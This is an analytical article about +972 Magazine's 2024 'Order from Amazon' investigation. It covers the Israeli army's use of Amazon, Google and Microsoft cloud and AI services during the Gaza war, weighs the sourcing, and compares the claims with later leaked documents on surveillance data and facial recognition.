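# The Israeli army and civilian cloud companies: +972's "Order from Amazon" investigation

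## What did the army's computing commander say in July 2024?

Yuval Abraham's *'Order from Amazon'* (2024) investigates the Israeli army's use of commercial cloud computing during the war in Gaza. Partner outlets +972 Magazine (in English) and Local Call (in Hebrew) published it on 4 August 2024. Responsible Statecraft reposted the full text as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* (IDF stands for Israel Defense Forces, the army's official name). Abraham's main allegation, based largely on accounts from anonymous intelligence officers, is that the army kept surveillance data on Gaza's population on Amazon's servers.

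The report opens with a talk by Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit. On 10 July 2024 she told about a hundred military and industry people that the army had turned to civilian cloud companies during the war. Abraham obtained a recording. The talk is firmer evidence than the anonymous testimony because a serving commander gave it under her own name, but it covers less than many later accounts of it suggest.

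### The unit, its clouds and Project Nimbus

Dembinsky's unit, the Center of Computing and Information Systems, is known by its Hebrew acronym, Mamram. It dates from 1959 and serves as the army's IT department. Its duties include the internal network, cloud systems, data processing and public websites, according to Urgent Communications' *IDF has rebuffed 3 billion cyberattacks since Oct. 7, colonel claims*, an extract from the trade site Dark Reading.

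Mamram belonged to the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, the branch that builds and defends the army's computing and communications systems. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.) Poulson's *Microsoft and Google have been working closely* describes Lotem, an umbrella organisation within the directorate that in 2024 housed Mamram and Matzpen, a software development unit. Brigadier General Yael Grossman, a former Mamram commander, headed Lotem, so Dembinsky had at least two layers of command above her within the directorate. The army closed Lotem in a reorganisation in December 2025.

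A cloud is a pool of servers that software divides among many users, so that nobody needs a machine of their own. Clouds differ in who owns the pool and what it connects to:

- On-premises means that users own and house the servers themselves.
- In a public cloud, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft owns the servers and rents out storage, computing power and AI services from its data centres.
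- An air-gapped system has no physical connection to the internet or other outside networks.

These categories can overlap. A commercial company can build an air-gapped cloud for a single customer, as planned for Project Sirius, a cloud for only the army and Defense Ministry. No company had a contract for it when Abraham's report came out.

Ownership also determines who maintains each part of the system. *Migrating the state into corporate clouds* (2024), a scholarly study of Israel's move to commercial clouds, quotes a Google trainer on this division of responsibility. With on-premises servers, the customer is responsible for everything from the building to the application. In a public cloud, the company manages the hardware, storage and communications, and the customer concentrates on the application.

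That study is about Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) date the contract to 2021 in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation, but according to the scholarly study, the companies won it in 2020. Its stated purpose was to get government ministries to move their information systems onto the two companies' servers. Officials spoke of moving "the entire Israeli state", which included the army. Each company had to build or convert three data centres in Israel, at least 25 kilometres apart. Google launched its Israeli cloud region in October 2022, and Amazon followed in August 2023, two months before the war. Microsoft did not win the Nimbus tender, but the army was already a customer of its cloud business, Azure.

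### From a phone call to "the civilian world"

The conference was "IT for IDF", held in Rishon LeZion, near Tel Aviv. Its organiser describes it in People and Computers' *Past Conferences* as an annual summit on military IT and security. Google Cloud had sponsored the 2022 edition, and according to Poulson the 2023 programme had an item on Nimbus and Sirius. In 2024 the organisers briefly listed Google as a sponsor again, then removed its logo.

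All Israel News' *IDF has fended off more than three billion cyberattacks since Oct 7* quotes the first part of Dembinsky's story at the greatest length. On the morning of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked southern Israel, she got a phone call and at first suspected a fault in the alert system. She soon understood the attack was broad, put on her uniform and drove to the base, where her unit began switching to emergency mode. She said private industry helped, as did the reservists Mamram called up for its own ranks.

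Reservists elsewhere caused the difficulty. The army mobilised hundreds of thousands of them within weeks, and many needed access to its systems. Dembinsky described several peaks in the number of users. One was manageable, but another, on 27 October, the eve of the ground invasion, was extraordinary, and she said Mamram reached the point of "allocating computing resources at 120% capacity".

None of the published quotations explain how anyone can allocate more than 100%, but ordinary practice in shared computing suggests an answer. Operators often promise more capacity than they own, much as airlines oversell seats, because users rarely all use it at once. Suppose an operator has 100 processors and promises 120 to various applications. When demand is low, every application gets the processors it needs. If all the applications need their full share at once, each gets about 83% of it, and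 a job that should take ten seconds takes twelve.

Queues make this worse. If work keeps arriving 20% faster than the servers can finish it, each hour adds another twelve minutes of unfinished work, and every new request waits behind it. Running out of memory can slow a server even more, because it may have to move data to much slower disks. Everyone shares the same pool of servers, so the slowdown also affects people whose own use has not changed. Dembinsky's figure could refer to promised capacity or actual load. Her word "allocating" suggests promised capacity, but she also spoke of overloads and slowdowns, so actual load had evidently caught up.

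Mamram first rationed computing power and storage and added servers to the existing data centres, using every spare machine in the army's warehouses. When that fell short, it set up an additional data centre. According to +972's account of the recording, this was still not enough, and Dembinsky said the army decided to "go outside, to the civilian world".

An anonymous security source told +972 that, in the same period, one intelligence system that was the basis for many attacks in Gaza had 30 times more users and "just crashed", and that the army considered moving it to a public cloud. This is consistent with Dembinsky's account, but it did not come from her.

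### What she called a weapon

The system that ran short of capacity was an internal cloud on military servers, which Dembinsky called the "operational cloud". It grew out of years of consolidation. The Jerusalem Post's *Mamram Commander* reported that in 2018 an earlier commander, Talya Gazit, said Mamram had been building separate networks for each unit and would now merge them into one hybrid cloud. A common platform lets units share one picture of the battlefield, but it also means that a surge in users can affect them all.

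Dembinsky described this internal cloud as a "weapons platform". It ran applications for marking bombing targets, a portal for live video from drones over Gaza, and systems for fire, command and control.

Abraham and his sources filled in some names, which do not come from Dembinsky's talk:

- Z-Tube looks much like YouTube and gives soldiers live footage from the army's cameras in Gaza, including those on drones.
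- MapIt is a shared interactive map on which soldiers mark targets in real time. A security source said that it looked as if every house had a target.
- Hunter also marks targets, and uses AI to detect patterns of behaviour. Colonel Eli Birenbaum, the commander of Matzpen, presented it at the same conference.

So Dembinsky used the phrase "weapons platform" for software on the army's own machines, not for Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. The army told +972 that the classified information and attack systems on the internal cloud had not moved to the companies' clouds. Taken literally, that reply covers only material that had been on the internal cloud. Abraham's allegation about surveillance data on Amazon's cloud could still be true. The companies could also have helped indirectly, because moving other work to their clouds would free space for targeting software on the internal one.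 It is unclear whether Mamram did this, because Dembinsky did not say which systems used the outside services.

### Why the companies, and for what?

Dembinsky gave two reasons for going to the companies. The first was that the army could buy unlimited storage and processing with a click, without having to find room for the machines in its own computer centres. The anonymous security source made the same point with example prices of a thousand dollars a month for ten servers and a million for a thousand servers. The second price is ten times higher per server, so the figures were surely not meant literally. The army had just emptied its warehouses of spare machines, so it is easy to see why capacity on demand appealed to it.

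Abraham reports that the army used to delete material it considered useless to make room for new data. Dembinsky said that since October the army had been working to "safeguard, save, and store all the combat materials". She did not say in that remark where the material was stored, and it was a security source who linked it to the companies' clouds.

The second reason, which she called the "most important" advantage, was AI. She spoke of a "crazy wealth of services, big data and AI" and said the army's systems had reached the point where they really needed it. She added that working with the companies had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

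This is her most consequential statement, but it is hard to interpret. She did not specify which services the army had bought or how they had helped, so the talk does not connect any one product to any one operation. "Operational effectiveness" could describe AI that helps to choose targets, but it could equally describe transcription, translation, or a logistics system that no longer freezes. The talk does establish that a senior computing officer thought the companies' services had helped the war effort and valued their AI above their storage.

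She apparently did not name the companies aloud either, though their logos were on display, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI allegedly aided Israeli targeting in Gaza through AI, cloud services*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from a later press report. According to +972, the logos of Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure appeared twice in her slides. Logos on a slide about cloud providers are good evidence that the army dealt with all three companies, but poor evidence of how much it bought from each.

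### Two records of one talk

Headlines about the July 2024 talk focused on Dembinsky's statement that the army had faced three billion attempted cyberattacks since 7 October and had blocked them all. That is nearly eleven million a day, which is plausible only if the total includes automated probes as well as serious attempts to break in. She gave no details about the attacks. The targets included the operational cloud, which she called a weapons platform.

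All Israel News's account of the overload ends with the extra data centre and does not mention the civilian companies, so a reader would conclude that the army had solved its problem with its own hardware. The Dark Reading extract does not mention the companies either. Both articles contain identical quotations about the morning of 7 October, so they probably share a source and should not count as independent evidence.

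Some of the July coverage did mention the companies. Two days after the talk, Haaretz published Oded Yaron's *IDF Computer Systems Targeted by Billions of Cyberattacks during War* (Yaron, 2024). Its abstract also leads with the three billion attempts, but ends by saying that Mamram increased its reliance on civilian clouds by working with companies such as Google and Amazon. Yaron may have taken those names from the slides, since Dembinsky reportedly did not say them aloud. The abstract does not mention Microsoft or the AI services that Dembinsky considered the main benefit.

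Abraham wrote that Dembinsky had "confirmed publicly for the first time" that the army used the companies' cloud storage and AI services in the Gaza war. Her talk may well have been the first public confirmation, but Haaretz had reported the connection before August 2024, and the army had not hidden all its use of public clouds. Poulson found that in August 2023 Lotem's LinkedIn account had described an army platform that connected four public cloud providers. From the recording, +972 added Dembinsky's explanation of why the army turned to outside providers, her emphasis on AI, and the three logos.

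### How later accounts changed it

Some of the errors in later coverage are small. The Palestine Chronicle's *Starting October 7* says Dembinsky told Haaretz about the cyberattacks, and *Israeli army cyberattacks*, a page by the security vendor Beyond Identity, describes this as an interview with the newspaper. She was speaking at the conference, and Abraham worked from the recording and did not interview her either.

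The Associated Press account by Mednick and colleagues supports +972 on the main facts: the strain on the army's servers, the greater reliance on outside vendors, and the three logos, which it places on a large screen behind Dembinsky. But it calls her the military's top information technology officer, which overlooks Lotem and the directorate above her. It also says she credited AI with the "very significant operational effectiveness". In +972's version, she credited working with the companies, which included storage and servers as well as AI. Readers of the AP version could easily think she said that commercial AI improved the army's attacks, but neither account quotes her saying that.

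A more serious change came in June 2025, in a report on corporate involvement by Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories. Computer Weekly's *Tech firms complicit in ‘economy of genocide’, says UN rapporteur* quotes the passage. Albanese wrote that the army's internal cloud overloaded in October 2023 and that Microsoft and the Nimbus companies stepped in, which is close to what Dembinsky described. Albanese then wrote that an Israeli colonel had "described cloud tech as a weapon in every sense of the word", citing the companies. The phrase "in every sense of the word" does not appear in +972's English text, though it may come from another translation of the talk. Either way, "cloud tech" merges the internal cloud, which Dembinsky called a weapons platform, with the commercial clouds, which she discussed separately and praised for their capacity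 and AI.

The distinction disappears in another retelling, Karama's *UN Expert Exposes Corporate Complicity in Israel’s War on Palestinians* (2025), which has the colonel saying that cloud infrastructure from Microsoft and Google had itself become the weapon. In +972's account of the recording, she said that about the army's own servers. Karama's version would be a far more serious admission, because an Israeli commander would be describing American companies' servers as part of the army's weaponry.

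## What did the investigation find on Amazon's servers, and how was it used?

Dembinsky did not say what the army kept on the companies' servers. Abraham learned that mostly from anonymous sources: seven intelligence officials involved in the Gaza operation since the ground invasion, and people in the Defense Ministry, the arms industry and the three cloud companies.

Three people with relevant experience did speak under their own names:

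- Colonel Avi Dadon ran the Defense Ministry's purchasing administration until 2023. He handled more than 10 billion shekels (about $2.7 billion) of military buying a year and often met representatives of all three companies.
- Anatoly Kushnir co-founded Comm-IT, an Israeli firm that had been helping army units move to the cloud since October 2023.
- Colonel Assaf Navot, a former senior army computing official, headed Comm-IT's defence division.

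None of them is quoted as saying that surveillance data is on Amazon's servers. Kushnir came closest when he said that the most secret material was not on the civilian cloud and the operational side was "definitely not there", but "there are intelligence things that are partially kept there". His admission is more credible because Comm-IT makes money by moving the army to the cloud, which gave him a commercial reason to play down how sensitive the material was.

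The main findings have anonymous sources:

| Finding | Sources |
|---|---|
| Amazon provides a server farm where the Military Intelligence Directorate stores masses of intelligence | Three intelligence sources |
| One of the directorate's data systems is on AWS | Three security sources |
| Officers used it for extra information before some air strikes | Three sources who took part in attacks |
| The army needed the companies' clouds to keep billions of audio files | Intelligence sources, number not given |
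| An officer worked with two screens and made "orders from Amazon" | One source |
| An officer used AWS to check who was in a crowded building | One intelligence source |
| Microsoft was due to host the surveillance data, but Amazon was cheaper | One source |

The groups of three sources may be the same people each time. The full text, which Responsible Statecraft reposted, cites no internal army or Amazon document about the system, so in August 2024 the claims about it depended on the witnesses. Three insiders agreeing about whose servers they were using is decent evidence, and much stronger than one officer's memory of one strike.

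### A store of "everyone"

The system on AWS held the results of mass surveillance in Gaza. Sources said it was useful because it could store information "on everyone" without limit. Most of what the army knew about armed operatives stayed on its internal computers. The directorate includes Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, but Abraham does not say which unit ran the system.

Targeted surveillance usually starts when an agency picks someone to watch, so the agency may have no information from before then. One intelligence source described the frustration of coming across an interesting person who had never been on the surveillance list. The cloud solved this problem because it already held information on him. Since the army collected information before choosing its targets, it kept material on a great many people who would never be of interest.

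Intelligence sources said the army needed the companies' storage and processing power to keep billions of audio files, as opposed to text or metadata (records of who called whom, and when), which take up far less space. They gave no total size. As a rough estimate, if the files were two-minute phone calls at ordinary telephone quality, each would take about one megabyte, and a billion would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. If each metadata record took 200 bytes, the metadata for the same billion calls would fit on a laptop.

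Several racks of disks can hold a few petabytes of data, and a well-funded army can buy them. So when sources said that military servers alone could not hold the material, they were probably describing the servers the army had at the time. Processing may have been the harder problem. Nobody can listen to a billion calls, so software has to transcribe and search them, which takes a lot of computing power. One intelligence source, who took part in discussions about moving to the cloud, recalled superiors saying that the companies already had good speech-to-text software, so the unit did not need to build everything itself. This shows that the army wanted to use the companies' software, but Abraham does not report that it ran the recordings through Amazon's.

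### How an "order from Amazon" worked

The officers' accounts give the outline of a routine:

1. An officer sat at two screens, one connected to the army's private systems and the other to AWS.
2. The officer searched the Amazon system for information needed in an operational task. One source called this making "orders from Amazon".
3. The results went from AWS to a closed military network.

"Order from Amazon" is a joke about online shopping. The source was describing a database search, and nothing in the account suggests that an Amazon employee carried it out.

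Abraham does not explain how the data crossed into the closed network. Militaries often use hardware that lets data into such a network but not out. The search itself still takes place outside that network. One person's calls may mean little among those of two million others, but a list of the names officers had looked up could be very valuable to an enemy.

A senior officer had proposed much the same arrangement in *The Human Machine Team*, a 2021 book credited only to "Brigadier General YS". According to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024), The Guardian identified him as Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, who had published the book on Amazon. Sariel asked how security agencies could use the "Amazon cloud" and feel secure, and suggested a special network in which the military's internal system and the public cloud could "communicate with each other all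 the time". He also wrote that Israel collected so much secret information that it could store it "only in companies such as Amazon, Google, or Microsoft".

That same year, the unit's deputy commander called the companies' AI "irreplaceable" in an Israeli intelligence journal and urged "new partnerships" with them. The article also hinted that the companies might benefit, since Military Intelligence held data that civilian companies "would pay a fortune" to see.

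Sariel's proposal does not prove that anyone built what he described, but he was in a position to act on it. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, report that he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, when he already commanded the unit. The proposal also doesn't fully match the officers' account. Sariel wanted two systems in constant contact, while an officer with two screens sounds more like a person linking two separate systems. The book is better evidence of timing, because it shows that the unit's commander was arguing for commercial storage two years before the war.

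### What it contributed to air strikes

Defence sources said the intelligence on AWS was of "negligible" operational use compared with what the army kept on internal systems. But three sources who took part in attacks said that in a number of cases it provided "supplementary information" before air strikes on suspected operatives, and that some of these strikes killed many civilians. Some targets were senior Hamas commanders. The army authorised the killing of "hundreds of civilians" in attacks on such commanders, according to an earlier +972 investigation.

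These statements are compatible. The army probably already had a lot of information about any senior commander it had been hunting for years, so bulk data would add little about him, but it could add more about the people around him, whom nobody had thought to watch. Still, no source said that a strike depended on the Amazon data. Abraham gives no dates, places or total for these strikes, so outsiders cannot match them to known attacks.

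The only case described in any detail ended without an attack. An intelligence source recalled a "really fateful" moment when the army located a senior member of Hamas's military wing in a large building with hundreds of refugees and sick people inside. The source used AWS to gather information on who was there. The army called off the strike because it could not tell exactly where in the building he was hiding and because it feared further damage to Israel's image.

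The source did not say that the surveillance data saved hundreds of lives, and neither of the reasons he gave was what the search had revealed about the people inside. But the case shows how an army can use surveillance data on everyone in targeting. If it knows who is in a building, it can spare them or estimate how many it will kill.

Lavender, an AI program, processed information on most of Gaza's residents and listed suspected operatives, including junior ones, for assassination. The reporters offer no evidence that it drew on the data in the AWS system, and they could not confirm that any civilian company had helped to develop it. Some readers will suspect a link because a program like Lavender needs data on nearly everyone, and the AWS system held such data.

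### Too many users or too much data?

The army lacked computing power for a sudden influx of users, as Dembinsky described, and separately lacked storage space for surveillance data.

The system that "just crashed" under "30 times more users" was an intelligence system, not Dembinsky's operational cloud. It is also unlikely to have been the surveillance store on AWS. Many attacks were based on it, whereas sources called the AWS material negligible, and the army was still only considering whether to move the crashed system to a public cloud. Abraham does not say what the army decided.

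Dembinsky said the applications for marking bombing targets, the drone portal and the command systems were on the army's own servers. Some retellings mix up the systems, and Argia's *Amazon Israelgo armadaren informazio biltegi amaigabea*, a Basque account of the investigation, puts these on AWS.

When many people use a system, the cloud's main attraction is how quickly the army can buy more servers. The source who described the crash gave example prices of a thousand dollars a month for ten servers and a million dollars for a thousand. The larger order is ten times as expensive per server, which would make sense if the million paid for ten months or for much better machines, but the source mentioned neither. Kushnir said that with its own systems, the army might wait months or even years for a new service.

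An army can also stop renting servers when fewer people need them. But it has to pay to store its recordings for as long as it keeps them, and the bill grows as it adds more.

The two shortages also differ in timing. According to Abraham, the army had used the surveillance system in Gaza since at least the end of 2022, although it did not consider the system particularly operational before the war. The overload of October 2023 therefore cannot explain why the system existed. At most, the war gave more officers a reason to use it and encouraged the army to keep more data.

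Abraham does not say whether the system was already on AWS in 2022, though his wording could mean that it was. Amazon's Israeli data centres opened only in August 2023, but Amazon could have hosted the system abroad before then. However, Kushnir said the new data centres mattered because they were under Israeli jurisdiction, so even sensitive security bodies could use them without fear of foreign courts. It seems more likely that the system started on the army's own servers, or another company's, and moved to Amazon later, but this is a guess.

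### Amazon, Microsoft and the contracts

Microsoft may have hosted the surveillance data earlier. Sources in the army and the arms industry said that for years Microsoft's Azure was Israel's main cloud provider and was sold to army units that handled classified information. One source said Azure was supposed to host the surveillance data until Amazon offered a better price.

But a later investigation, summarised in TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”* (2025), found that military intelligence had kept Palestinians' phone calls on a custom Azure cloud since 2022. If so, Amazon did not win all of the surveillance work with its lower price, and the two companies may have held different parts of the data. The billions of audio files may not all have been on Amazon's servers. Abraham's sources gave them as the reason for turning to tech companies in general, and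 the 2024 text does not quite say that Amazon stored them all.

Failing to win the Nimbus tender weakened Azure's position. Kushnir said most government and military agencies had built systems on Azure, but the Defense Ministry had since begun a "certain migration process" to Google and Amazon, which sped up during the war. Sources in the cloud companies said Amazon was competing aggressively to become the army's top provider. Industry sources said other countries' security agencies follow Israel's lead, and Dadon called the army's business "a laboratory" for the companies and "the strongest marketing" they could get.

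Multiple security sources told Abraham that the army bought far more from all three companies after October 2023, and that most of its purchases from Google and Amazon went through Nimbus. The surveillance store may be an exception, because the army can also buy through Defense Ministry tenders or contracts older than Nimbus, and the reporters could not confirm which it used. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, from November 2026, cites a Guardian report that Israel moved sensitive intelligence data to AWS under Nimbus. That makes it more likely that the surveillance store also came under Nimbus, but does not confirm it.

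The army was planning a separate air-gapped cloud, Project Sirius, for its most secret systems. The financial newspaper Globes first reported the project in 2021, though Dadon said discussions about such a cloud had gone on for more than a decade. He had been in contact with the cloud companies about it. He said it was only for the army and Defense Ministry, but three security sources expected all Israeli security agencies to use it. They also said it would use the big cloud providers' infrastructure.

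The best document on these plans is a job advertisement that the army posted on its website in May 2024. The army was seeking an expert to move military systems to Nimbus and prepare "core, operational systems" for Sirius. So it intended to put even its operational systems on a cloud built with commercial providers, as long as that cloud was not connected to the internet.

### What stayed inside, and who worried

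The army replied that the classified information and attack systems on its internal cloud had stayed there. This is compatible with the central finding if the surveillance store was never on that cloud, or if the army did not treat its contents as classified. Earlier press reports had said that the army would upload only unclassified material under Nimbus. Abraham carefully reports only that the companies were serving "army units that deal with classified information", and such units also have plenty of unclassified material.

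The army can also use the companies' software without moving its data to their servers. Navot said the challenge was to bring the "brain" of the civilian clouds, such as their AI services, into the army's internal systems "without it living outside". Microsoft offers "disconnected containers", which package a program with what it needs to run so that a customer can use it on its own servers without an internet connection. In 2022 Itai Binyamin, an AI expert then working with Azure and later with AWS, explained the containers to graduates of Mamram and demonstrated Microsoft's facial recognition tool finding the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video. Abraham does not report that the army used the tool in the war.

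People in the army disagreed about the security risk. An intelligence source recalled asking whether it was safe to send information to an outside company and being told that the cloud's value far outweighed the risk. An army source thought there was "something scary" about giving profit-seeking companies "intimate information about a lot of people" in the occupied territories. Other security sources were less worried because they thought raw intelligence became sensitive only once the army turned it into targets. One said it would not be "really scary" if Iran got hold of the raw intelligence. The sources seem to have been weighing different harms, since a leak might do very little damage to Israeli intelligence and still expose the private lives of the people under surveillance.

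Dadon compared uploading material to handing someone else the keys to a Mercedes that the army needed, and said he did not know how to solve the problem. To find a person to "eliminate", he said, the army collects billions of details that seem uninteresting, but it has only five minutes to combine them when it needs to work out where the target is at a given hour. On its own servers, the army constantly has to delete what it thinks is unnecessary. In the cloud it can keep everything, and the collection grows by "several orders of magnitude". He thought the move was almost impossible to reverse, because the army would have to delete most of what it had collected, and he could not see it doing that.

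Dadon is probably right about the army's reluctance, but the obstacles are mostly capacity and habit. Customers can normally copy their data out of a cloud if they have somewhere to put it. The army could spend heavily on its own disks or move the whole collection to a competitor, so his argument implies that it depends on commercial clouds in general more than on Amazon.

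## Have later documents borne the report out?

Abraham's August 2024 account of what the army kept on the companies' servers relied almost entirely on unnamed sources. Journalists have since obtained internal records on Microsoft and Google and, in November 2026, on the army's use of Amazon. These records support most of what he reported. But the most detailed ones concern Microsoft, and evidence that the army kept intercepted calls on Azure does not confirm that it kept anything on AWS.

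| Claim from 2024 | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army bought much more during the war | Documents, with figures | Documents on requests for more access, no figures | Testimony |
| Customers included units that handle classified material | Documents | Not in the reported documents | Documents and testimony |
| The army wanted AI as well as storage | Documents | Documents | Documents on one project |
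| Surveillance data was on the company's servers | Documents, testimony and Microsoft's own finding | Not in the reported documents | Documents on photographs, mostly testimony on the rest |
| Officers used that data before air strikes | Testimony | Not in the reported documents | Testimony |

The reports behind this table are not all independent of each other. +972's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, from January 2025, was a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. It drew on Defense Ministry commercial records and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, some of which Drop Site News had obtained. Abraham also co-wrote the Guardian's later reports on Microsoft and Amazon with Harry Davies.

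The Associated Press and the Washington Post worked separately. The AP reviewed internal Microsoft data and interviewed Israeli officials and company employees, and the Post obtained documents from Google. The AP's data may overlap with the January leak, in which case its report is a second reading of the same records. Neither newsroom's documents can be used to check the claims about what the army stored on Amazon.

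### How much more did the army buy?

The Microsoft records have the only usable figures:

| Measure | Change | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services, October 2023 | 7 times | The month before the war | +972 |
| AI services, March 2024 | 64 times | The month before the war | +972 |
| AI services, March 2024 | Nearly 200 times | Around the week before 7 October | AP |
| GPT-4, from October 2023 | 20 times | The pre-war period | +972 |
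| Cloud storage, first six months of war | Up 60% | The four months before | +972 |
| Data stored, July 2024 | Doubled, to over 13.6 petabytes | Apparently just before the war | AP |
| Use of servers, first two months of war | Up almost two-thirds | Not stated | AP |

The figures of 64 and nearly 200 are both for March 2024. If both newsrooms had the same total for that month, the AP's starting point must have been about a third of +972's. An unusually quiet week or a different definition of "AI services" would explain the difference. Neither outlet published the underlying amounts. The army had started buying GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, only in August 2023, so even modest use later would be a large multiple of the starting point.

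The storage figures are less dramatic but more informative. If the amount doubled to 13.6 petabytes, the army already had nearly seven petabytes on Microsoft's servers before the war. This fits the earlier evidence that the army was building up its data well before the rush of users in October 2023.

The Defense Ministry also paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024, according to +972 Magazine. That is over $500 an hour, and enough work for about a dozen full-time engineers. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft's Israel ties during Gaza massacres exposed in leaked files* repeats the $10 million figure from Drop Site News, but that figure comes from the same leak, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that the company acknowledged in May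 2025 that it had sold the army AI and cloud services during the war.

The evidence on Google concerns the Israeli military's demand for its AI. Middle East Eye's *Google facilitated AI tools for Israeli military during war on Gaza* summarises the Washington Post's documents. Soon after the war began, a Google cloud employee escalated Defense Ministry requests for more access to the company's AI. Similar requests followed in the spring and summer of 2024, and in November 2024 the military asked for Gemini, Google's main AI model. One employee warned that Google could lose the business to Amazon if it didn't provide more access.

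That warning partly supports Abraham's account of Amazon competing hard for the army's business. But there is still no published figure for how much the army bought from Amazon, so that part of the claim rests on the security sources from 2024.

### Who the customers were

Abraham wrote that the companies served units that deal with classified information. The January 2025 records identify several among Azure's customers:

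- Ofek, an air force unit, manages large databases of potential targets for air strikes.
- Sapir maintains the Military Intelligence Directorate's computing and communications.
- Unit 81 makes surveillance equipment for Israeli intelligence.
- Unit 8200 and Matzpen, the software unit whose commander presented Hunter, also bought services.

The Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal branch, was also a customer. The records do not show how each unit used the services it bought, and a sensitive unit can use cloud services for office work.

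About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which +972 Magazine took as a sign that the army may have used the tools for combat or intelligence. That seems reasonable, but an air-gapped system can run a company's software on the army's own machines, so these purchases don't show that classified data went to Microsoft's data centres.

In August 2024 the army's spokesperson told +972 that classified information "is not transferred to civilian providers". Internal Microsoft documents cast doubt on that denial. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025 with Local Call and the Guardian, Unit 8200 told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. The unit may not have carried out all of this plan. Still, the reported plan goes further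 than Abraham's 2024 claim, which was only that such units were customers.

### What the AI was for

Dembinsky did not say what the army did with the companies' AI. In the Microsoft records, translation made up about half of the army's average monthly use of AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The army also bought document analysis and speech-to-text, which matches the account of the intelligence source who recalled superiors praising the companies' transcription software.

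An Israeli intelligence officer gave Mednick and colleagues a more concrete account. He said the army used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages. He could search a long text for a conversation between two people, or for people giving each other directions, and officers could then cross-check the results with the army's own AI systems to pinpoint locations. His account appeared six months before Abraham and Davies reported the store of calls on Azure, so it is useful separate support for their report.

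Google's documents concern Vertex, a service for applying AI to a customer's own data. Vertex could be used for almost anything, and the Post found no explicit record of how the ministry used it.

### The calls on Azure

The August 2025 investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. It described a segregated area of Azure, built for Unit 8200 after Sariel and Nadella met in late 2021. Until then, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, according to the sources, it could keep the calls of millions of people, and it aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

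By July 2025 the army had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The Dutch servers' share equals about 200 million hours of audio, or six billion two-minute calls. Recording a million calls an hour would produce that much in about eight months. The project had been under way for more than three years, so Unit 8200 probably recorded at a much lower rate, compressed its files heavily or deleted old ones. It is also unclear how much of the data was the unit's, since dozens of army units used Azure.

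The leaked documents establish the amount of military data and Unit 8200's plans for moving to Azure, while the description of the contents as Palestinians' phone calls came largely from the sources. Microsoft said it had been unaware of any such surveillance, and the army said Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that a month later Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms by storing surveillance data in Azure, a conclusion that undercut both statements.

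The investigation also complicates the explanation sources gave in 2024, that the recordings could not fit on military servers alone. A source familiar with the Azure project said it cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. So the army could probably have built the storage itself, and Sariel's enthusiasm for the cloud mattered as well as the shortage of space. Kushnir's point about jurisdiction is better supported. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, which would be a good reason to prefer data centres inside the country.

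This makes Abraham's similar claim about Amazon more plausible, because it shows that Israeli intelligence was willing to keep mass surveillance data with an American company. In January 2025, three Unit 8200 sources told +972 that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought storage and AI services from AWS for gathering intelligence. But they may be the same three people who spoke to Abraham the year before, and no published document supported their account at the time.

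### The 3.5 million photographs

The first documents about army data at Amazon appeared in a Guardian report by Davies and Abraham on 16 November 2026, which also drew on interviews with military sources. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the army sent 3.5 million pictures of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The department responsible, Rolling Stone, told Amazon it wanted to use Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, for a face recognition project.

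The department takes its name from a database on the Palestinian population. NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026) says the database holds personal details, identity card photographs, relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings for millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of this is routine administrative records of military rule, and most people are in the database because they live in the territories, whether or not they are suspected of anything.

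Rekognition can find a face in an image and describe its features as a list of numbers. It then compares that list with the lists for faces the customer has stored and returns the closest faces, each with a similarity score. The customer decides how high a score must be to count as a match.

The choice of threshold matters with a collection this large. If the army chose one that let through one wrong match in every million comparisons, a search of 3.5 million photographs would still produce three or four wrong faces on average. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an incident register that relies on press coverage, notes that the documents do not show what threshold the army used or whether people checked the results.

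After the ground invasion, soldiers also routinely photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, and the army compared the pictures with its databases to identify people and flag suspected militants, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Davies and Abraham could not determine whether any of these pictures were among the 3.5 million.

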